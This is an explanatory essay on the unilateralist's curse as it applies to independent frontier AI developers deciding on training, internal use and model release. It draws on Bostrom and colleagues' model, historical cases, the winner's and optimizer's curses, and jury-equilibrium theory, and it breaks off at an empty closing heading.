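# The unilateralist's curse among independent AI developers

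## What is the unilateralist's curse, and what can one AI developer do alone?

The unilateralist's curse arises when several people or organisations can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on its own judgment, the step happens as soon as one of them thinks it worthwhile, whatever the others think. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic actor, and harmful steps happen more often than they should, even when every actor is honest and wants the best for all. The companies that build the most capable AI models may be in this position, since each decides for itself what to train, use and publish.

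*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gave the problem its name, which echoes the "winner's curse", in which the winning bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the prize. An Oxford working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), set out the same model before the journal article did. Even earlier, Armstrong (2012) wrote a mathematical addendum to a draft, titled *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*.

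In one of their invented cases, twenty technologically advanced countries can each cool the earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air, and each decides separately whether to do so. Nineteen decide against it. One concludes that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the planet's average temperature drops by almost a degree. Each country estimates the step's true value, meaning its worth to everyone together, and every estimate contains some error. If the true value is negative, the countries that see this hold back, but that doesn't stop another country from going ahead. This result doesn't require any country to be selfish, and it follows even if the estimates are too low as often as too high. Armstrong (2016), in a reply to the article, pointed out that most cities could probably afford such a project, and that with so many able to start one, somebody almost certainly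 would.

In what Bostrom and colleagues call a unilateralist situation, each member of a group can bring about an outcome for all, whether the others help or object. The curse concerns steps that do net harm. When a step does good, having many possible actors is an advantage, because a few overcautious ones cannot prevent the rest from acting. Bostrom and colleagues also include the reverse case, in which any one member can veto a step, so the most pessimistic judgment decides. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

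### Rabbits and the hydrogen bomb

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a settler in Victoria, Australia, imported rabbits from England to hunt. Bostrom and colleagues use him as their clearest historical case. Many landowners could have imported rabbits, but the one who did was Austin, who reportedly said that a few "could do little harm". The 24 animals that landed had thousands of descendants within three years. Rabbits then spread at about 100 kilometres a year, the fastest rate recorded for an introduced mammal, and they still cost Australian agriculture about $200 million annually.

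These figures come from a genetic study by Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, which confirms Austin's part. Of the 62 mainland Australian rabbits they sequenced, 57 belonged to a single group that ranged across the continent, which they traced to his shipment. Settlers had been bringing rabbits to Australia since 1788, but those were mostly domestic animals that died out or stayed near the settlements. Austin's shipment included rabbits caught in the wild, which were probably better suited to the country.

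Austin judged the risk to be small after seventy years of mostly harmless introductions. The damage also depended on which rabbits he chose, whereas the model of the curse assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it. And he wanted the hunting for himself, so he is a poor example of an actor who cares only about the common good. Still, the case shows that one landowner's misjudgment was enough to cause damage that more than a century of pest control has not undone.

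The other example fits the motives in the model better. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small American magazine, published an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Five governments already knew the secret: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China (Morland 1999, *The Holocaust Bomb*; a 1981 book review in *The Christian Science Monitor*). Bostrom and colleagues write that only four are thought to have known it, and that all four had kept it. Morland worked out the design from encyclopaedia articles, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He and his editors believed that secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy, and that openness would do more good than harm.

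Others who saw the draft disagreed. A political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology urged the magazine not to print it, and when the editors refused, he sent it to the Department of Energy. The government obtained a court order that delayed publication for six months. It dropped the case after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from a second amateur describing what he had deduced about the bomb. Stopping the magazine had achieved little because someone else was still free to publish.

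It is much less clear whether publication did harm. Officials had told the court that the article could shorten the time another country would need to build a hydrogen bomb. More than twenty years later, Morland could still count only the same five acknowledged thermonuclear powers. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who at first told him that millions would suffer, later wrote that the article had taken the glamour out of bomb design and had probably helped to slow the spread of weapons. Morland has an obvious interest in that verdict, and the difficulty of obtaining the materials may explain the absence of new hydrogen bombs better than anything he published. Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open. Although the case is good evidence that a magazine can overrule five governments, it does little to show that publishing was wrong.

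### What makes such a situation worse

The danger grows with the number of actors. Suppose a step does moderate harm, and the typical error in an actor's estimate is as large as that harm. A single actor would wrongly go ahead about one time in six. With four actors, as in Bostrom and colleagues' example, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about one in two.

Noisier judgments have a similar effect, because they push the highest estimate further above the truth. If the typical error of those four actors doubles, the chance of a mistaken step rises to about 77 per cent. If it halves, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. Judgments about the most capable AI models are probably fairly noisy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing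 tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, the American developer Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its newest public model might help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Two careful companies could reach opposite conclusions about a release from results like these.

The curse is worse when a step is irreversible, because a single actor who overestimates the step's value can make a mistake that nobody can correct. Reversible steps are still subject to a milder form of the curse. Bostrom and colleagues mention the resources used to undo a bad step, the harm that may occur before anyone notices, and the possibility of a wasteful struggle between those who want the step and those who do not.

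### What one AI developer can do alone

The AI models at issue consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". The developer sets these in a training run, in which many thousands of chips process data and gradually adjust the weights, usually over weeks or months. The developer then decides who may use the model. Zhang describes the options as a spectrum from use inside the company to publication of everything. The table lists the main steps.

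| Step | What the developer does | Whom it affects | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Produces the model's weights | Mainly the company at first, then rivals who learn from the result | Partly: it can stop the run and delete the weights, but others keep what they have learned |
| Internal use | Puts the model to work within the company, for instance on code or research | Staff at first, then everyone whom the resulting products and models reach | Partly: it can switch the model off, but the work remains |
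| Staged release | Gives selected outsiders access first and widens the circle later | The chosen users and the people their work touches | Largely: it can halt the widening or withdraw access |
| Access through its servers | Lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's machines | Users and the wider public | Largely: it can restrict or end access, but cannot recall answers |
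| Open weights | Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Anyone whom any copy can reach | No |

A developer needs chips, electricity and money for some of these steps, but it does not need its rivals' consent for any of them. The law does little to change this. According to Zhang, governments have so far dealt with the misuse of advanced AI for weapons and hacking mainly by requiring transparency, as California and the European Union do, and have seldom prescribed technical measures.

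Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible act. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call it "one-directional" because a company can always open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes weights, so hostility to openness cannot explain this view. Once the weights are out, the developer cannot see who runs them or for what purpose. Users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on new examples) and then pass the altered version on. A company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but a fix to an open model reaches only those who choose to install it. Safety tests also become much less useful because, as *A Multi-Tiered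 AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains, a test of the original model does not carry over to the versions that others derive from it.

Publication may still do more good than harm. Tse and colleagues list large benefits: outside researchers can inspect open models, hospitals and other users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and power spreads beyond a handful of firms. They also observe that the largest models need so much computing power that mainly well-resourced groups could misuse them. But misjudging the balance of benefit and harm is more serious because publication can't be undone.

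A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers retains far more control. It can watch for abuse, tighten its filters, cut off a customer or shut the model down. A staged release uses the same controls more cautiously, as when Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. But others can still copy some of a hosted model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers fine-tuning highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy from. It does help others catch up, and they keep the answers they have collected even if the developer shuts down the original model.

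Outsiders find it hardest to observe how a company uses a model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, and that competition may lead those companies to offer less of their best technology to the public. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), legal duties apply mostly to external release. The paper contrasts this with medicine, where an American drug company must submit its trial plans to the regulator before testing begins. Competitors can see a public release but not internal use, so a developer that holds back may not know whether the others are holding back too.

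A company cannot fully reverse a training run. It can stop the computers and erase the files, but it cannot erase the knowledge that a method works. In the similar case of the *Progressive* affair, a group of government-laboratory scientists complained in April 1979 that the authorities, by going to court, had tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct, which nobody could have learned from public sources. An AI company that announces a new ability likewise confirms to its rivals that the goal is within reach and worth funding, even if it never releases the model. This gives away less than publishing the weights would, because rivals still have to do the work.

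### Who can take these steps

In late 2026 the most capable models come from a few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI are some months behind and publish the weights of many of their models. All of them count here as frontier developers, meaning organisations that can train models at or near the highest current capability. Zhang reports an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, though on some tests the gap has been smaller. OpenAI has also published model weights. The model it released in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

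The lag means that the number of actors in a unilateralist situation grows over time. When the best model is first finished, perhaps one or two companies can take a step that requires it. Within a year, several more can probably build an equally capable model, and any of them can publish it. If the leading companies all decide to keep a dangerous ability off the internet, their agreement protects the public only until another developer reaches the same level and judges for itself whether to release it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reasons to expect more such developers, since distillation and methods for spreading training across many sites increasingly let organisations with smaller budgets build powerful systems.

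## Why does the most optimistic estimate decide the outcome?

Any one actor can take the step alone, so only the group's highest estimate of its value matters. How often that estimate leads to a mistake depends on how harmful the step is, how large the errors in the estimates are and how many actors there are. Bostrom and colleagues combine these three factors in a short formula.

The step's true value is V*, and there are N actors. Each actor's estimate is V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and average zero. The actors are naive, which means each takes the step if its own estimate is above zero, without considering what the others' restraint might imply.

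Let F(x) stand for the probability that an error is no larger than x. If the step is harmful, V* is negative, and an actor mistakes the step for a good one only if its error is larger than the harm, −V*. The probability of this is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

With the remaining probability, F(−V*), the actor holds back. Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N actors hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one actor goes ahead, so the probability of a mistaken step is

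P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

In their examples, Bostrom and colleagues draw errors from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The standard deviation is the typical size of an error, so the earlier example of moderate harm, as large as a typical error, corresponds to V* = −1. About 84 per cent of errors are below 1, so a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The probability that all actors hold back is 0.841 to the fourth power, or 0.501, with four actors and 0.422 with five, so P is 49.9 per cent with four actors and 57.8 per cent with five.

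The table gives P for other cases.

| Number of actors | Mild harm (V* = −0.5) | Moderate harm (V* = −1) | Severe harm (V* = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% | 37% |

Mildly harmful steps are almost certain to go ahead once there are ten actors. Severe harm is easier to recognise, but more actors still make it more likely that someone will miss it. With five actors, the chance of a mistaken step is 50% when the harm is about 1.1 times the typical error in an actor's estimate, and with twenty actors it is 50% even when the harm is 1.8 times that error.

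Bostrom and colleagues prove in their working paper that P also approaches 100 per cent as the number of actors grows, however harmful the step. As long as each actor has some chance of making a large enough mistake, F(−V*) is less than one, and a number below one shrinks towards zero when repeatedly multiplied by itself. The only exception is a step so harmful that no possible error could make it look good.

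For the most harmful steps, the chance that someone acts can rise very slowly as actors are added. If V* is −3, at least one of five actors takes the step less than 1 per cent of the time, and it would take more than 500 actors to make that more likely than not. These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve, under which only about one estimate in 740 is too high by more than 3. If one in fifty were that far off, at least one of five actors would take the step about 10 per cent of the time. The risk of a catastrophic step therefore depends more on how often very large errors occur than on the size of a typical error.

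If all five actors tended to overestimate the value of the step by half a unit, the probability of a mistake at V* = −1 would rise from 58 to 84 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues regard such a bias as a separate problem, since it would affect a single actor too. If the actors instead tended to underestimate the value by half a unit, the probability would fall, but it would still be 29 per cent, and adding actors would raise it again.

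### Why good steps suffer no matching loss

The group misses fewer good steps than it takes bad ones, even though errors are as likely to be too low as too high, because a good step fails only if every actor underestimates it enough to reject it. If a step has V* = +1, one actor alone would wrongly reject it 16 per cent of the time, but five actors would all reject it only about once in 10,000 cases. Even if the step is barely worthwhile, with V* = +0.1, all five reject it only 2 per cent of the time.

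Extra actors make both beneficial and harmful steps more likely. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues calculate the expected value of leaving a step to naive actors by multiplying its true value, V*, by the probability that at least one of them takes it. Moving from one actor to five raises the expected value of a step worth +1 from 0.84 to almost 1 and lowers that of a step worth −1 from −0.16 to −0.58.

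Which effect matters more depends on the share of available steps that are good. Suppose that half are worth +1 and half −1. A single actor then gains 0.34 per step on average. Two actors also gain 0.34, because among the steps the first rejects, the second takes as many good ones as bad ones. A group of five gains 0.21, and a group of twenty gains 0.02. A very large group takes almost every step, so its members' evaluations no longer screen out the bad ones.

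If nine steps in ten are good, however, taking all of them yields 0.80 on average, more than the 0.74 that one actor achieves by judging each step. So the formula shows that a world with many independent actors is bad at stopping harmful steps, but it does not by itself show that such a world does worse overall. The weakness matters most where harmful steps are common or where one could outweigh many good ones.

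### How the largest error grows

The highest estimate in a group equals V* plus the largest of the N errors. Each error averages zero, but the largest tends to be positive and to grow with N.

Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each actor's error is +1 (too optimistic) or −1 (too pessimistic). One actor's error averages zero. With two actors, at least one gets +1 in three cases out of four, so the larger error averages +0.5. With five, all of them get −1 in only one case out of 32, so the largest error averages about +0.94. Each actor's judgment is as good as before, but a larger group is more likely to include someone who is too optimistic.

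The same reasoning works for any distribution of independent errors. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) shows that the largest error is below x with probability F(x)^N, since all N errors must be below x. The formula for P contains this expression because a harmful step goes ahead exactly when the largest error exceeds the harm.

If errors are normally distributed, the largest error averages 0.56 standard deviations with two actors, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. With thirty actors, it averages about two, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introductory essay. The growth slows because each new actor raises the maximum only by exceeding one that is already high. Going from one actor to five adds 1.16, but the next five actors add only 0.38. The few companies at the frontier of AI are therefore enough to produce much of the effect, if their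 errors are independent.

### The winner's curse

Oil companies ran into the same problem when they bid against one another for drilling rights. Three engineers at Atlantic Richfield (Arco), Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, described it in a 1971 article on competitive bidding. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, their assignment was to prevent a repeat of a sale in which Arco won everything it bid for and strained its budget for a couple of years. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) recounts their finding that leases in the Gulf of Mexico had returned less since 1950 than an account at the local credit union, even though the area seemed to hold plenty of oil and gas.

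Suppose a tract is worth $10 million to any company that drills it. Five companies estimate its value at $6, $8, $10, $12 and $14 million, so their average is right. To leave room for a profit, each bids 90 per cent of its estimate. The most optimistic company wins with a bid of $12.6 million and loses $2.6 million. Its geologists may be right on average across all the tracts they assess, but the company mostly wins the tracts they overestimate. *On Competitive Bidding*, a later mathematical analysis, supported the engineers' hypothesis and extended it well beyond oil leases.

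Thaler distinguishes two forms of the winner's curse. The winner may pay more than the prize is worth or, in the milder form, still profit but by less than expected.

In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. On 77 per cent of the tracts, the winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up. These gaps suggest, but do not prove, that bidders' estimates varied widely. Thaler notes that they also do not prove that any bidder was irrational.

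Studies disagree about whether the companies profited. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969 and calculated an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied the same sales with a lower discount rate and different assumptions about prices, and concluded that the companies would have made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, a survey of the research, describes the curse's existence as hotly debated among economists.

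Experiments provide clearer evidence because the experimenter knows what the prize is worth. Bazerman and Samuelson held 48 auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. A group that is too pessimistic on average can still produce a winner who is too optimistic, as with the five pessimistic actors above.

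In experiments by Kagel and Levin, groups of three to five bidders usually made a profit, while groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction on average. In theory, bidders in the larger groups would have gained $4.68 by becoming more cautious, but they bid more aggressively. Bidders have some reason to do this, because a low bid is less likely to win against many rivals. An actor that cares only about the common good has no such reason, since it gains nothing by being the one to act.

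The two curses also differ in who suffers from the mistake. A company that overpays for a tract bears the loss itself, and if it keeps overpaying, it will run short of money or learn to bid less. When an actor takes a harmful step in a unilateralist situation, the loss falls on everyone, including those who judged correctly. An auction also normally has a winner even if all the bids are low, whereas in a unilateralist situation nothing happens if every estimate is negative. A harmful step is therefore taken only if the highest estimate is wrong about whether the step is good at all, not merely about how good it is.

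### The optimizer's curse

A single decision-maker can make a similar error without any rivals. Suppose that a manager compares three projects, each worth 100, and that her analysts value them at 92, 103 and 111. She picks the third, expects 111 and gets 100. James Smith and Robert Winkler, of Duke University, named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In the winner's curse, the most optimistic of several bidders wins. In the optimizer's curse, one person picks whichever of several options has the highest estimate. In the unilateralist's curse, several actors judge the same step, and the most optimistic of them decides the outcome.

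Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the curse does not require the options to be equally good. The option that looks best has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, and a true value no higher than that option's. It is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best option is. The error in the truly best option's estimate averages zero, so the overestimate of the option that looks best averages zero or more.

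The curse is strongest when the options are equally good, because their estimates then differ only through error. With three such options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It falls as the options move apart. If the true values are −1, 0 and +1, the disappointment is 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. Smith and Winkler first reported 0.22 because of an error in their simulation, which they corrected a year later (Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse").

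*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who had independently co-written a paper on the problem in 2007, points out that the mistake lies in how much the manager expects from the chosen option. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option that looks best is still the best bet, but the manager should expect less from it. In the unilateralist's curse the overestimate does more damage, because it leads an actor to take a harmful step that the actor would not have taken after judging it correctly.

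The optimizer's curse can also lead to bad choices when some estimates are noisier than others. In an example from a reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, one box holds 50 gold coins and has a reliable label. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their unreliable labels range from 36 to 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest number gets 45 coins instead of 50.

An AI developer may face both curses in turn. Before consulting anyone else, it has probably chosen among several versions of a model or several release plans, and it is likely to overrate the one it prefers. Suppose five developers each consider three versions of a harmful step, all with V* = −1 and independent errors. Fifteen estimates instead of five could then come out positive, and the probability that at least one developer goes ahead rises from 58 to 93 per cent. In practice the errors for similar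 versions would be correlated, so the increase would be smaller.

### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain evidence and to combine it with a prior, meaning what the decision-maker had reason to expect before the analysis. When both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is a weighted average:

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior average

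The weight α equals 1 / (1 + r²), where r is the typical error divided by the typical difference between a true value and the prior average. The estimate gets half the weight if the errors are as large as the real differences (r = 1), and 80 per cent if they are half as large. If they are twice as large, it gets only 20 per cent, so the adjusted figure stays close to the prior.

Suppose the true values of three options come from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the errors in estimating them are equally spread out. The highest of the three estimates averages 1.20, but the option it describes is worth only 0.60 on average. The formula halves every estimate, which gives the correct expected value. It also reduces noisy estimates more than reliable ones, so a decision-maker who uses it can avoid choosing the box with the unreliable 60.

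The correction is only as good as the prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities would come from. An oil company can consult its record on hundreds of earlier leases, but a new technology may have no comparable record. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that there is so little data on rare disasters that conclusions about them depend heavily on the choice of model, and different actors therefore reach very different views.

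Even a correct adjustment may not stop a unilateralist. If the prior average is zero, shrinking an estimate of +0.8 by half gives +0.4, which is still positive, so the actor goes ahead. Five such actors would take a step with V* = −1 just as often as before, 58 per cent of the time, because shrinkage makes their estimates smaller without changing the sign.

The result changes if actors have reason to think such steps are usually harmful. With a prior average of −1 and a weight of one half, an estimate must exceed +1 for the adjusted figure to be positive, which in effect raises the action threshold T from zero to one. The chance that one of the five takes the harmful step falls to 11 per cent. But each actor still adjusts only its own estimate. The manager in the optimizer's curse can see the figures for all her options, whereas a developer usually cannot see its rivals' estimates. To allow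 for those estimates, it would have to infer what it could from its rivals' restraint.

### Why a majority does better than its most optimistic member

More judges can lead to worse decisions, even though large groups are often wiser than individuals. The classic argument for the wisdom of large groups is a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between two alternatives, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states two conditions. Each voter must have the same probability of being right, which must be above one half, and the voters must be right or wrong independently of one another. If both conditions hold, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches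 100 per cent.

A few votes may mislead, but as the number of votes grows, the share that are correct settles near each voter's chance of being right, which is more than half. The basic model of the unilateralist's curse meets the conditions for this result. When a step is harmful and the actors' errors are symmetric and independent, each actor is more likely than not to recognise the harm.

So the same five judgments can lead to very different results, depending on the decision rule. At V* = −1, a majority of five actors wrongly favours the step about 3 per cent of the time, while at least one of them favours it 58 per cent of the time. The actors are equally well informed in both cases, but at least three must err for a majority to approve the step, and a single error is enough when each can act alone.

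Bostrom and colleagues describe Condorcet's theorem as a result about the group's average estimate, although strictly it concerns majorities. The average also becomes more accurate as the group grows, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Its typical error falls from 0.45 with five actors to 0.22 with twenty, while the highest estimate goes from 1.16 too high to 1.87 too high. Each additional actor has information that could improve a joint decision, but nobody uses that information if everyone acts alone.

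Real groups are rarely as reliable as Condorcet's theorem implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they rely on the same evidence or were trained in the same methods. These shared errors make a large majority less reliable, but they also keep the most optimistic estimate closer to the others.

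## Would fully rational developers escape the curse?

A developer that cannot see its rivals' estimates can still consider what it would mean if they all held back. If someone else takes the step anyway, the developer's own choice changes nothing. Its choice matters only if everyone else holds back, most likely because they think the step is harmful. A rational developer should therefore use pivotal-actor reasoning and ask whether the step still looks worthwhile if nobody else is willing to take it.

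Developers can all decide at the same time, without knowing what the others will choose, because each considers only the case in which its own decision makes a difference. Developers who reason this way avoid the mistakes that a large group of naive actors would almost certainly make. But they still take some harmful steps, and they miss good ones that naive actors would have taken.

### Bid shading and the action threshold

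Rational bidders in an auction make a similar correction, known as bid shading. A company wins a tract only if its estimate is the highest, so it should work out what the tract is worth given that every rival's estimate was lower. Suppose that five companies' estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $3 million, and that the companies know nothing else about the tract. The highest estimate will be about $3.5 million too high on average. A company that estimates $14 million should therefore expect the tract to be worth about $10.5 million if it wins, and should bid less than that to make a profit.

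Bostrom and colleagues apply the same idea to the unilateralist's curse. In their example, the true values of possible steps follow a standard normal distribution, so good and harmful steps are equally common. The errors in the actors' estimates also follow a standard normal distribution. A single actor does best by acting whenever its estimate is above zero. If two actors can each take the step, the best threshold for both is 0.54, and with four actors it is about 1.

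An actor in the group of four whose estimate is exactly 1 is indifferent between taking the step and not taking it. Values and errors are equally spread out, so shrinking the estimate towards the prior halves it to 0.5. Supposing that the other three estimates all fell below 1 then lowers it by another 0.5, to zero. The table shows how often at least one of the four takes the step, first if they are all naive and then if they all use the higher threshold.

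| True value of the step | Four naive actors (T = 0) | Four actors with T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9% | 0.5% |
| −1 | 50% | 9% |
| −0.5 | 77% | 24% |
| +0.5 | 99% | 77% |
| +1 | 99.9% | 94% |

The higher threshold prevents most of the harmful steps, but the group now misses almost a quarter of the steps worth +0.5. The change is still worthwhile on average. Across all possible steps, four naive actors gain 0.23 per step, less than the 0.28 that one actor would gain alone. With the higher threshold they gain 0.33, and actors who knew every true value would gain 0.40.

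Caution has a similar drawback in auctions. *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2003) shows that fear of overpaying can stop companies from bidding and so prevent some worthwhile sales.

### Why following one's own signal is not an equilibrium

The thresholds above are the best ones for the group. Whether each actor would choose to keep to them depends on whether they form an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. The standard analysis comes from research on juries. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied juries that need a unanimous vote to convict. One juror's vote then changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who has seen signs of innocence may infer that, in that case, the others saw signs of guilt, and so vote to convict as well. Unanimity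 can therefore make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and a larger jury may even convict innocent defendants more often.

Developers in a unilateralist situation have the same problem, because a step is taken unless they all hold back. In a simple version of the model, a step is equally likely to be good or harmful, and the gain from a good step equals the loss from a harmful one. An actor therefore wants the step if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be good. Each of 15 actors receives an independent private signal, favourable or unfavourable, which is right 75 per cent of the time.

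Suppose first that everyone follows their own signal. An actor with a favourable signal considers the case in which its choice is decisive, which means that the other 14 all received unfavourable ones. One of these cancels its own signal. Each of the remaining 13 makes harm three times as likely relative to benefit, so the odds are about 1.6 million to one that the step is harmful. The actor should hold back despite its favourable signal. For N actors whose signals are right with probability p, the general formula is

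P(good | own signal favourable, all others hold back) = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(N − 2))

With three or more actors, this is always below one half as long as the signals are better than guesses. So a rational actor would not be naive if everyone else is.

If everyone instead always held back, whatever their signals, their restraint would carry no information. An actor with a favourable signal would have only that signal to go on, conclude that the step was 75 per cent likely to be good, and go ahead. So a rule of never acting is not stable either.

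The stable answer lies in between. Actors with an unfavourable signal hold back, and those with a favourable one go ahead with some probability a. If the step is good, each of the others receives a favourable signal 75 per cent of the time, so it holds back with probability 1 − 0.75a. If the step is harmful, it holds back with probability 1 − 0.25a. An actor is willing to randomise only if both choices look equally good to it, so the evidence from the others' restraint must exactly offset its own favourable signal, which makes the step three times as likely to be good as harmful:

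3 × [(1 − 0.75a) / (1 − 0.25a)]^14 = 1

The solution is a ≈ 0.15. At this value, all 14 others hold back about 20 per cent of the time when the step is good and about 60 per cent of the time when it is harmful. Their restraint therefore triples the odds that the step is harmful, which cancels the actor's own evidence that it is good. The actor would prefer to hold back if the others went ahead more readily, because their restraint would then be stronger evidence of harm, and would prefer to act if they were more reluctant.

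In a group of fifteen naive actors, at least one would take a harmful step 99 per cent of the time. A group of fifteen rational actors would take it 43 per cent of the time and miss a good one 18 per cent of the time. As the number of rational actors grows without limit, these rates approach about 42 and 19 per cent. Rational actors therefore escape the curse in its original form, in which someone almost certainly makes the mistake once the group is large enough.

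The rational group is still not very good at deciding. Averaged over good and harmful steps, 15 rational actors err about 30 per cent of the time, while one alone would err 25 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the 15 would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

In another equilibrium, one actor follows its own signal and the rest never act. This would bring the error rate back to 25 per cent, but the group would first have to agree on who that actor is. The results also depend on how the loss from a harmful step compares with the gain from a good one. If the loss is twice the gain, a large group takes harmful steps only 18 per cent of the time but misses 54 per cent of the good ones. If the loss is at least three times the gain, a favourable signal is never enough to justify acting, so no one acts.

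A company is unlikely to decide a release by drawing lots. The randomness in the two-signal model stands in for differences in the strength of the evidence, which the model leaves out. In the earlier example with graded estimates, an actor does not need to randomise because it can act only when its estimate is unusually high. This is also why a larger group of rational actors does better in that example but slightly worse in the two-signal model. A high enough estimate can outweigh the others' restraint, whereas every favourable signal in the two-signal model is equally weak.

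### Do people reason this way?

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested this directly in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. They put volunteers into juries of three or six and gave each juror private information about the defendant's guilt. Some juries decided by majority and others needed unanimity to convict, and the experimenters varied whether jurors could deliberate first. Under the unanimity rule, many jurors voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. This suggests that ordinary people can at least partly grasp that their vote matters only in certain cases.

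The juries' verdicts fitted the theory less well. It predicted that unanimous juries would convict more innocent defendants than majority juries, but they convicted fewer. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both results with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, a single mistaken vote for acquittal prevents a conviction. Likewise, when a group of developers all mean to hold back, a mistake by any one of them is enough for the step to go ahead.

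Bidders in oil auctions appear to have behaved more rationally than those in the laboratory auctions described earlier. In *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (2003), Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter examined 1,260 tracts off Texas and Louisiana that received bids in nine sales between 1954 and 1970. Companies could survey these tracts before bidding but could not drill, so they had similar data but often interpreted it differently. The economists estimated each tract's actual value from its production up to 1991, less royalties and drilling costs, and concentrated on the 12 companies and consortia that bid most often.

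They then compared the average value of the tracts on which a company bid a given amount with the average value of those it won at that price. The difference measures how much winning should lower a company's estimate of a tract's value. It was $2.7 million per tract, in 1982 dollars, where there were at most six potential bidders among the large companies, and $6.1 million where there were more. Most of the companies allowed for this. On the more contested tracts, they bid only about a third of what the tracts they won were worth on average. The data clearly contradicted a model in which bidders ignored what winning implied about a tract's value.

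On the less contested tracts, though, the companies tended to overestimate values when they bid high, and Texaco consistently bid more than its tracts were worth. The companies could also learn from hundreds of similar tracts and from their own losses, which an AI developer considering an unprecedented release mostly cannot do.

People may also make only part of the correction. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) uses a model by the economists Eyster and Rabin that measures how far a bidder neglects the link between what others do and what they know, on a scale from zero (fully rational) to one (ignoring the link entirely). If the 15 actors in the earlier example were halfway along this scale, each would act on a favourable signal about 27 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a fully rational actor. The group would take a harmful step about 65 per cent of the time, compared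 with 99 per cent for naive actors and 43 per cent for fully rational ones, so it would get somewhat more than half of the improvement that full rationality brings.

### Could developers reason their way to agreement?

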